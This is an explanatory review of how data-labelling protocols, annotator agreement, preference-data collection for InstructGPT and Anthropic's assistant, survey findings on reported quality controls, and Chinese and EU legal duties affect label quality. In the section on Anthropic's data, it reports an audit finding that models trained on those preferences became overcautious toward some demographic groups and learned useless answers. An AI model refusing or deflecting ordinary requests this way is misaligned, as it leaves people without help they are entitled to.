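Projects that don't choose between recording annotators' own views and applying a single standard may end up with data that suits neither purpose. Röttger and colleagues could not clearly classify two of the 11 datasets of hate speech and other abuse they looked at as either type. One of the two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but these included whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which left annotators to decide what was problematic.

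To show how much instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 British crowdworkers to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Ignore your own feelings and use the detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
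| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. Annotators in this group agreed with each other no more than those in the descriptive group did, and disagreements in both groups tended to be about the same posts. The control group apparently fell back on their own opinions. "Abusive" is open to interpretation, which may be why detailed text helped here when it had made no difference to the labelling of the surgical images.

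Kappa was low in these two groups, despite raw agreement above 70%, because roughly 80% of the answers in each were apparently the same label.

The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, many of which are clear cases. Röttger and colleagues chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. They also do not report how often the prescriptive group applied the guidelines as intended, so some of its agreement may be on wrong labels.

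### What a detailed standard makes visible and what it hides

A detailed protocol helps a project learn from disagreement between annotators. If two annotators are given the same rule and choose different labels, either one of them misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and the project can find out which. A written standard also lets outsiders see what the labels mean and challenge them. When 20 people label posts by intuition, the dataset still reflects a standard, but nobody can look it up. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate-speech datasets should be prescriptive, because their purpose is to train models that give a definite answer.

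Outsiders can challenge written instructions only if they can read them. Facebook's moderators worked from about 300 pages of guidelines, which became public in 2021 through a whistleblower.

The main objection to prescriptive labelling is that the protocol's author decides a disputed question for everyone else. A kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators can apply the author's definition of hate speech, but not that they or the people targeted by hate speech agree with it. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate comments as toxic. If all annotators follow a rule that fixes the label for such comments, the data no longer show this difference.

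Some differences of view may not be worth preserving. Other research found that annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A descriptive dataset would record that tendency, and a model trained on it might learn to penalise the dialect. Targeted instructions reduced racial bias in one study but did not eliminate it. Nor can rules remove all judgement. *Hate Speech Criteria* points out that even experts applying criminal law may disagree about what counts as hate speech.

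Descriptive labelling is also hard to do properly. The project has to decide whose views it wants and then recruit enough of those people. One project on the harassment of women journalists, for example, asked women journalists to do the labelling. A project needs a random sample of about 100 people for each post to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of a population that finds the post hateful. One study of toxicity had 641 annotators, but for only 15 posts.

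Many projects instead ask three people for their opinion and keep the majority answer. If 40% of the population finds a post hateful, the chance that a majority of three will call it hateful is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

When a question has more than one defensible answer, a single label depends on whom the project happened to ask and doesn't show that opinion was divided. A project that wants to record opinions should keep every annotator's answer.

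A project can also pursue the two aims in sequence. A descriptive pilot would show which items people disagree on, and therefore where a prescriptive protocol most needs a rule.

### Asking annotators to reconsider their labels

Keeping every annotator's answer also keeps their mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from differences of view by asking annotators whether they still stood by the reasons they had given for their labels. The four annotators were the first author and master's students in computational linguistics. They read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

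At least a month later, the same four people read everyone's reasons with the names removed and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own reason.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second sentence false because the text mentions cents, not dollars. Two others noted that the text gives no maximum price. In the second round, the first annotator rejected their own reason, although two of the other three accepted it.

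Of the 878 different labels that the items received, 129 (15%) were errors by this definition. The paper also reports that annotators identified errors in 37.6% of items, but this seems to include items where one annotator rejected a reason while another stood by the same label, since 129 errors can have affected at most 26% of items.

| Labels kept | Krippendorff's alpha | Average labels per item |
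|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors still accepted their reasons | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those whose reasons most colleagues accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The rise to 0.69 is partly automatic, because discarding labels that most of the other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence that some of the disagreement was error, though annotators had read each other's reasons and may have deferred to them. After annotators had reconsidered their own labels, items still had 1.5 labels on average. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so both errors and remaining variation may be more common than usual.

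The method is time-consuming. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per item. That may be practical for a test set, or for a sample large enough to show whether a protocol needs more rules.

Automatic methods were worse at finding errors than annotators who checked each other's reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues scored how well each method ranked errors above correct labels, where a random order would score about 15%. Methods based on how a small model learned each label scored 18–23%, and GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 31%. Counting how many fellow annotators accepted the reasons for a label scored 47%. Most of the automatic methods' false alarms were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. A project that deletes everything such a tool flags could therefore lose minority views along with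 the errors.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* re-analysed the second round to see whether the disagreement came mainly from the items or from the people. On average, a judge had about a 90% chance of accepting a reason. The statistical model implies that a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. Items varied almost as much as judges did. Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict.

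The paper concludes that annotators held different but coherent views on this task, so projects should preserve their disagreement. It recommends better instructions where most of the variation comes from the items. But the estimate for judges comes from only four people, and a strict judge may simply expect better explanations. The paper acknowledges that pairs could also agree because they use the same mental shortcut. The items also varied a lot, so clearer instructions might still have helped.

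### Disagreement after a protocol has been revised

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement can remain after a careful pilot. The study, from the Chinese payments company Ant Group and a university in Shenzhen, adapted its guidelines from real annotation work. For each of seven tasks, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 items and reported anything that confused them. The researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items.

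The table covers the six tasks for which the researchers could calculate kappa.

| Task | Possible labels | Length of guidelines (characters) | Items on which at least four of five agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of purchase on a bill | 31 | 9,236 | 86.1% | 0.84 |
| Category of a poster image | 24 | 7,668 | 82.5% | 0.81 |
| How identifiable an image is | 3 | 12,487 | 62.3% | 0.59 |
| Whether an image matches a text | 3 | 3,907 | 89.9% | 0.56 |
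| Type of social media text | 15 | 27,529 | 44.8% | 0.45 |
| Privacy of disease information | 2 | 4,499 | 80.1% | 0.39 |

The tasks with the longest guidelines had some of the lowest agreement, perhaps because difficult tasks need more rules. At least four of the five annotators usually agreed when matching images to texts, so the modest kappa for that task is probably due to one label being very common.

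Ke and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreements reflect genuine differences in judgement, because only about 1% of items produced no consensus. This argument is weak because five people choosing between two labels always produce a majority, however bad the guidelines are. A gap in the guidelines would also tend to split annotators between two readings instead of scattering them across many.

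An example from Ke and colleagues fits this explanation. Three annotators classified a payment to the Leisure Tea House as "Food & Dining" and two as "Culture & Leisure". The guidelines put beverages in the first category, and bars and card rooms in the second. A sentence assigning tea houses to one of them would have settled which to use. The study shows that plenty of disagreement can remain after one round of clarification, but it does not show that further rules would have failed to remove it. Ke and colleagues do not report agreement in the pilot, so it is also unclear how much the revision helped.

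### Detailed instructions for InstructGPT

For preference data, a protocol also has to specify what to do when good qualities conflict, such as when the more helpful of two answers is less truthful or may help someone do harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI handled this for InstructGPT, an early model trained on people's rankings of AI answers. About 40 contractors passed a screening test, received training and detailed instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

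The instructions for the final evaluation define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. A helpful answer, for instance, should not assume that "football" means American football. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally come first, but annotators should prefer a much more helpful answer if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. The protocol is mostly prescriptive, but in borderline cases annotators use their own preference, by asking themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

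The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening raised agreement. OpenAI did not test less detailed instructions, so the effect of its detailed instructions is unknown.

The agreement rate doesn't show how many of the choices were mistakes. Suppose every pair of answers has a better one, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 16.4% of the time. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

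0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726

The agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but every pair divided opinion 83.6% to 16.4%. The project would need a second round like the one in VariErr to distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion.

### Light instructions for Anthropic's preference data

In the same year, Anthropic deliberately gave its annotators little guidance and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked to an AI model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

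Anthropic reasoned that human feedback is most valuable when people have complex intuitions that are hard to write down. It hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. It therefore selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement.

When Anthropic reviewed its workers, about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. The dataset therefore isn't a survey of a broad population, and its labels don't follow a stated standard either.

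Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and called this agreement poor. The figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because it measures agreement between researchers and workers, not among workers. On a matter of taste, a worker who disagrees with a researcher hasn't necessarily made an error. But some choices were harder to defend, such as workers often preferring replies with links that did not work, which a rule to test links could have prevented.

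Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset by reading a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations in which workers had tried to provoke the model. They examined the replies the dataset records as the less harmful choice.

| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
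| Harmful: complies with the request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

These results don't mean that 88% of the labels were errors, because the instructions told workers to judge only which reply was more harmful. If one reply is gibberish and the other explains how to steal a car, preferring the gibberish is correct. If both replies are harmful, the dataset still records one of them as preferred. A model trained on such choices may learn to give useless answers.

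Chehbouni and colleagues blame Anthropic's decision not to define harm. Workers interpreted the word so differently that their attempts to provoke the model range from a question about alphabet soup to violent crimes, all given equal weight. A definition with levels of severity would have helped, but it would not have given workers a good reply to choose when both were bad. For that problem, the figures in the table suggest a different remedy, such as an option to reject both.

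Chehbouni and colleagues also trained small models on the data and report that the models became more overcautious about some demographic groups than others. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the provocative conversations than in the helpful ones. This imbalance came from what workers chose to write, so checking their choices between replies would not have revealed it.

### When users do the labelling

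ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions but have no particular reason to choose carefully. The usual detective controls don't work here, because the company can't hide gold items among questions that users write themselves or require anyone to answer twice.

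Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is then

½ + η(μ − ½)

Here μ is how often attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. A developer can estimate η from each user's past choices and discard those of inattentive users.

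Telling a random clicker from an attentive user takes many choices. In 20 choices, a random clicker has about a 6% chance of picking the stronger model at least 14 times, while an attentive user has a 39% chance of picking it fewer than 14 times.

The simplest version of the method also assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time would look like someone clicking at random, so the filter would remove a real preference. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account, which may reduce this problem.

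### Criteria drift

A protocol's author may not know what the standard should be until they have seen some of the items. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people who build products with language models tried a tool for checking a model's output. The model had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. Participants set criteria for a good answer and graded answers as good or bad.

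As participants graded, their criteria changed, which the paper calls criteria drift. They reinterpreted existing criteria and added new ones. One participant who graded before choosing criteria discovered rules that were missing from the instructions given to the model. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples beforehand. Several wanted to change their earlier grades.

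Criteria drift can distort comparisons. If a rater becomes stricter over time and grades all of model A's answers before model B's, model A will look better than it is. Mixing the answers in random order spreads the effect over both models.

The study had only nine participants, who volunteered through Twitter, spent at most 40 minutes with the tool and applied their own criteria. It is better evidence about people who write protocols than about annotators who follow them, and it doesn't show whether criteria stop changing after a few hundred items.

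OpenAI's experience suggests that drift can continue for much longer. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the instructions changed over the course of the project as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. At first, labellers judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They had to speculate too much about how someone might use the answer, so OpenAI replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

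The items can also change. Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly during part of its data collection, so annotators kept seeing answers from new models. A pilot can catch early problems, but it can't cover answers that no model has produced yet.

### Protocol versions and relabelling

None of these studies tested a procedure for changing a protocol during labelling, but their findings suggest one. A project team would number each version of the protocol and store the version, the annotator and the date with every label. After each change, the team would work out which old labels the new rule could affect and have annotators redo those.

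Suppose a project has labelled 10,000 posts for hate speech and then adds a rule for posts that quote a slur to condemn it. A word search finds 600 posts that contain a slur, and annotators relabel all of them. To check whether the rule affects other posts, the project draws 300 at random from the remaining 9,400. One group of annotators relabels these under the new instructions and another under the old ones.

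The second group is needed because some labels will change even when the rules stay the same. If 6% of labels change under the new version and 5% under the old, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the figures are 15% and 5%, the new rule has affected posts that the search missed, and the project needs to relabel more of them. The whole check takes 1,200 labels instead of 10,000.

A change of priorities is harder to contain because no word search can find the pairs of answers whose ranking it would reverse. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI asked labellers to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation it put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A project with both sets of labels would have to redo one before combining them, or else keep them apart. A test set should use one version of the instructions throughout, since otherwise a model could lose points for following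 a rule that applied to only half of the questions.

In descriptive labelling, a changed opinion doesn't make the earlier label wrong. A project that asks the same people again should keep both answers and ask the question in the same words, because a difference caused by new wording could look like a change of opinion.

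## What projects report doing and what the law requires

Experiments and audits show what particular controls can achieve, but not how many projects use them. To find out, researchers have read hundreds of published papers and counted the controls each one mentions. This method misses any control that a project used but didn't report, such as careful training of annotators.

### Controls mentioned in dataset papers

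Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets in leading language technology conferences and journals. In 314 of these, people had labelled, written or at least checked the data. The table gives the share of papers with manual annotation that mention each control.

| Control | Function | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum approval rate or number of past tasks | Preventive | 26% |
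| Pilot | Preventive | 22% |
| Annotator training | Preventive | 18% |
| Qualification test | Preventive | 18% |
| Agreement statistic | Detective | 52% |
| Separate step to validate labels | Detective | 41% |
| Estimate of the error rate | Detective | 18% |
| Gold items | Detective | 9% |
| Refinement of the guidelines or label set | Both | 10% |
| Feedback to annotators | Both | 8% |

Papers report ways of detecting errors more often than ways of preventing them. About half (52%) mention no measure for selecting, training or managing annotators, while 34% mention no way of estimating quality. Some of this difference may reflect what authors think is worth publishing, since a training session is easier to leave out than an agreement statistic, which is a result that fits in a table.

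Agreement, the most widely reported control, doesn't measure correctness, and about half the time authors gave the figure without interpreting it. Some called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Far fewer papers estimated an error rate. Their samples were usually small, with a median of 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The median reported error rate was 6%. With a sample of 200 items, that rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, which would narrow the interval to about 4% to 8%.

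Of the papers in which several people labelled each item, 46% did not clearly explain how the project combined their answers, and 34% used a majority vote. Only two papers used the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each annotator is for each label and weights their votes accordingly. This would reduce the influence of annotators who click at random.

Klie and colleagues also graded each paper overall, rating about 25% excellent, 45% sufficient and 30% subpar. A subpar paper reported no annotator agreement, validation, inspection, error rate or other control, except perhaps combining several labels per item. Many of these papers described the annotation briefly or not at all, so the grade partly measures how well each paper reports the work. For example, 18% of papers reported training annotators, but if only half of the projects that trained annotators said so, the true share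 would be 36%.

One of the researchers spent over 100 hours coding all the papers and went through them several times to correct mistakes. There was no second coder, so the study could not measure how often someone else would have coded a paper differently. The sample also favours popular datasets from leading venues, so Klie and colleagues expect their figures to make datasets in general look better than they are. They did not examine whether datasets with more controls had fewer errors.

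### Changes since 2018

A newer survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers more papers and shows how reporting has changed. It counts annotation tasks instead of papers, because one paper may describe several tasks with different annotators and instructions. It covers 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. The researchers used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details of each task, after testing it on 72 other tasks that people had coded.

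Across all years, 34.1% of tasks had guidelines complete enough to repeat the work, and 18.7% reported annotator training. By contrast, 90.4% reported where the annotators came from. The table compares the two halves of the period.

| Reported detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines available | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Agreement statistic | 34.5% | 42.0% |
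| Method of settling disagreements | 22.6% | 24.4% |
| Quality control or filtering after labelling | 28.1% | 23.9% |

Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated their agreement percentages out of all the statistics used, since some tasks had several. The table converts their counts into shares of tasks. The shares for agreement and disagreement would be higher among tasks with several annotators, because neither applies when only one person labels each item.

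Reporting of the two preventive controls grew most. The small rise in reported methods of settling disagreements could easily be due to chance. Among projects that used crowdworkers, the share that reported screening them rose from about half to roughly two-thirds. The share of all tasks that reported such screening fell from 24% to 18%, but only because fewer projects used crowdworkers.

In 2022, the dividing year in the table, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. The checklist may not account for all of the doubling in the availability of guidelines that the table shows. Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the average share of relevant details that papers reported each year, and it was already rising steadily before 2022. It stepped up slightly that year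 and then rose more slowly.

The mix of papers probably doesn't explain the slowdown. More and more tasks involved judging AI models' output, which papers describe in less detail than the creation of datasets, but reporting levelled off for both kinds of task at about the same time. Four yearly averages on each side of the change are too few to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign of a large one. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason: authors fill in such checklists themselves, and peer reviewers rarely check the answers.

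The figures for guidelines are also less certain than those for training. Gemini matched the settled human answer in 87.5% of the test tasks for training, but only 72% for guidelines. Two people coding independently agreed on guidelines in 66% of tasks. Deciding whether a stranger could repeat the work from an appendix takes judgement. If Gemini made similar mistakes in both periods, the rise is more reliable than the exact percentages.

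### How many projects publish their instructions

Other surveys give quite different figures for published instructions. Mei and colleagues found guidelines in about half of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long texts written by AI models. Ruan, Wang and Wan, in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024), found them in about 30% of the evaluation papers they examined.

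Instructions seem to be even scarcer in medical imaging. The team that tested three sets of instructions on surgical images also looked at 96 competition tasks registered in 2020 and 2021 with MICCAI, the main international society for medical image analysis. Organisers have to complete a form that asks for the labelling instructions or a link to them. The team excluded 20 tasks whose organisers had a good reason to withhold the instructions, for example because they would have revealed the position of unusual objects that competitors had to find. Of the remaining tasks, 76% provided no instructions.

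| Survey | Material | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klie and colleagues | Dataset papers | A description of the labels, a picture of the software, or the guidelines | 60% |
| Mei and colleagues | Evaluations of long texts | Any information about guidelines | About half |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | All kinds of annotation task | Guidelines complete enough to repeat the work | 34% |
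| Ruan and colleagues | Human-evaluation papers | Released guidelines | 30% |
| Surgical-image team | Medical imaging competitions | Instructions or a link to them | 24% |

Much of the variation comes from the standard each survey applied. Mei and colleagues deliberately gave credit for any information, however little, while Kunilovskaya and colleagues required enough detail for someone to repeat the task. The figures don't show how many projects had written instructions, since a project can give its annotators a 30-page manual and never publish it.

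Ruan and colleagues found at least one defect, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale, in 77% of the published instructions they examined. This figure doesn't measure how many labels were wrong as a result, because an annotator may guess correctly what a vague sentence means, or never meet an item to which it applies. Most surveys count only whether a project has a written protocol, and the finding shows that having one is little evidence of its quality.

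The surveys are labelling projects too and had some of the same difficulties. Mei and colleagues revised their codebook over four rounds, then trained their three other coders for three weeks on 15 papers. On yes/no questions, the trained coders still matched the lead researchers' answers only 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. A lead researcher later rechecked 105 of the papers that others had coded.

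### What annotators and their customers blame

The surgical-image team also surveyed 363 professional annotators at five companies about what causes problems in their daily work, and kept the answers of the 298 who had read the questions carefully and answered consistently. Poor instructions were the most common cause, ahead of difficulty concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%). Most of the annotators also wanted their customers to put more time and resources into writing instructions.

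Annotators have some reason to blame the instructions rather than themselves, although half admitted to lapses in concentration. They can say which instructions confuse them, but may not know what would fix the problem. For example, the fuller text they favoured made no difference in the team's experiment.

Companies in the car industry make similar complaints. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier interviews identified 18 recurring kinds of annotation error in systems that help vehicles perceive their surroundings. The interviewees traced these errors to vague guidelines, a lack of expertise and poor communication between the companies involved.

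Peng and colleagues propose splitting the protocol into two documents. In the first, the customer and the annotation company agree on the purpose of the data, the labels, the checks and who may change the rules. In their worked example, the customer audits 10% of the labels every week, each batch is marked with the version of the rules used to label it, and all annotators are retrained after a major revision.

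The second document breaks the instructions into separate rules. Each rule describes a situation, what the annotator should do, why, and how a checker can tell whether they did it. If a pedestrian's legs are hidden, for example, the annotator draws the box around the whole estimated body, because the software needs the position of the feet to predict where the person will walk. Under another rule, annotators ignore reflections in shop windows, because labelling them could make a car brake when no one is there.

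Giving a reason could help annotators with cases the rules do not cover, but nobody has tested this system in real annotation work. Peng and colleagues listed 44 causes of the 18 kinds of error and judged that the first document addresses 29 of them and the second addresses 18, with some overlap. These are their own judgements, and a rule aimed at an error doesn't always prevent it. The format also doesn't guarantee consistent rules. One part of the paper tells annotators to flag an image with a visible face, while another suggests blurring the face.

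### Training and agreement across studies

The surveys discussed so far count controls without linking them to results. *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011) looked for such a link in a statistical analysis of 96 earlier studies. Klie and colleagues report in their summary that agreement was higher where annotators had received better and more intensive training. They also note that experts benefit from training, because they may know the subject but not the project's labels and rules. Only one of the dataset papers they examined mentioned training for experts.

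The correlation does not prove that training caused the higher agreement, because projects that train annotators may differ in other ways. Suppose that well-run projects average 90% agreement and others 70%, with or without training. If 8 in 10 projects with training are well run, but only 2 in 10 of those without it, average agreement will be 86% with training and 74% without. A simple comparison can also understate the benefit of training if project managers mostly provide it for difficult tasks, where agreement is naturally lower.

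Bayerl and Paul also found that reported agreement depended on the purpose of the annotation and on how researchers calculated the percentage. Agreement was lower with more annotators, but this does not mean that the labels were worse. Two people may use only part of the range of labels, so they can appear more consistent than a larger group.

*ADRA-Bank* (2025) is a test of AI systems that carry out academic research. Its experts trained by summarising the same pilot papers and reviewing each other's work. Two experts then annotated each item independently, and a senior annotator settled the differences. Before the differences were settled, the two experts agreed 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. Recording this one case in a survey would add little evidence that training improves agreement, because the experts might have agreed just as often without it.

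None of these surveys compared each project's controls with an independent audit of its labels, so they can't show whether training also makes labels more accurate.

### Legal duties in China and the European Union

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under Article 8, companies that label data while developing a model must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, give annotators the necessary training and supervise their work. They must also assess the quality of the labels and spot-check their accuracy. Under Article 19, regulators who inspect a company can require it to explain its labelling rules.

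Article 8 does not specify how much training is necessary, how many labels to check or what error rate is acceptable. If 5% of labels are wrong, a spot check of 20 labels has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no errors.

A national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers labelling platforms, rules, staff and the verification of labels. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies in the way Article 8 does. Because it focuses on security, a project could meet the standard and still make many ordinary labelling mistakes.

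Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets data requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must manage their data appropriately, including its annotation and labelling. The data used for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. An annex to the Act also requires developers to describe their labelling procedures, where relevant, in the system's technical documentation.

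The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 10 already binds a particular system therefore depends on the current text of the Act.

| Duty | Source | Function |
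|---|---|---|
| Write clear, specific and workable labelling rules | China, Article 8 | Preventive |
| Train annotators | China, Article 8 | Preventive |
| Supervise and guide annotators | China, Article 8 | Both |
| Assess quality and spot-check labels | China, Article 8 | Detective |
| Meet requirements for platforms, rules and staff | China, 2025 standard (recommended) | Mainly preventive |
| Verify labels | China, 2025 standard (recommended) | Detective |
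| Manage annotation and labelling appropriately | EU, Article 10 | Either |
| Keep data as free of errors as possible | EU, Article 10 | Sets a goal, not a method |
| Describe labelling procedures | EU, technical documentation | Supports both |

China explicitly requires both kinds of control, while the EU lets developers choose how to reach the required quality. A European developer would find it hard to show that its data are as free of errors as possible without a detective control, such as an audit. It would also need a written standard to audit against.

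None of the surveys provides evidence that these rules have reduced labelling errors. Klie and colleagues collected their papers in 2022, before any of the rules applied. Kunilovskaya and colleagues included papers up to 2025 but did not compare companies or countries under different laws. The closest parallel is the ACL checklist, which had no clear effect on reporting. Legal duties may have more effect because regulators can inspect and penalise companies.

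The spot checks required in China could eventually provide some evidence, if companies published the results along with their sample sizes and labelling rules. To measure the law's effect, auditors would also need to check labels made before August 2023 against the same standard as newer ones. Otherwise, a company that wrote stricter rules to comply with the law might appear to be making more errors than before.
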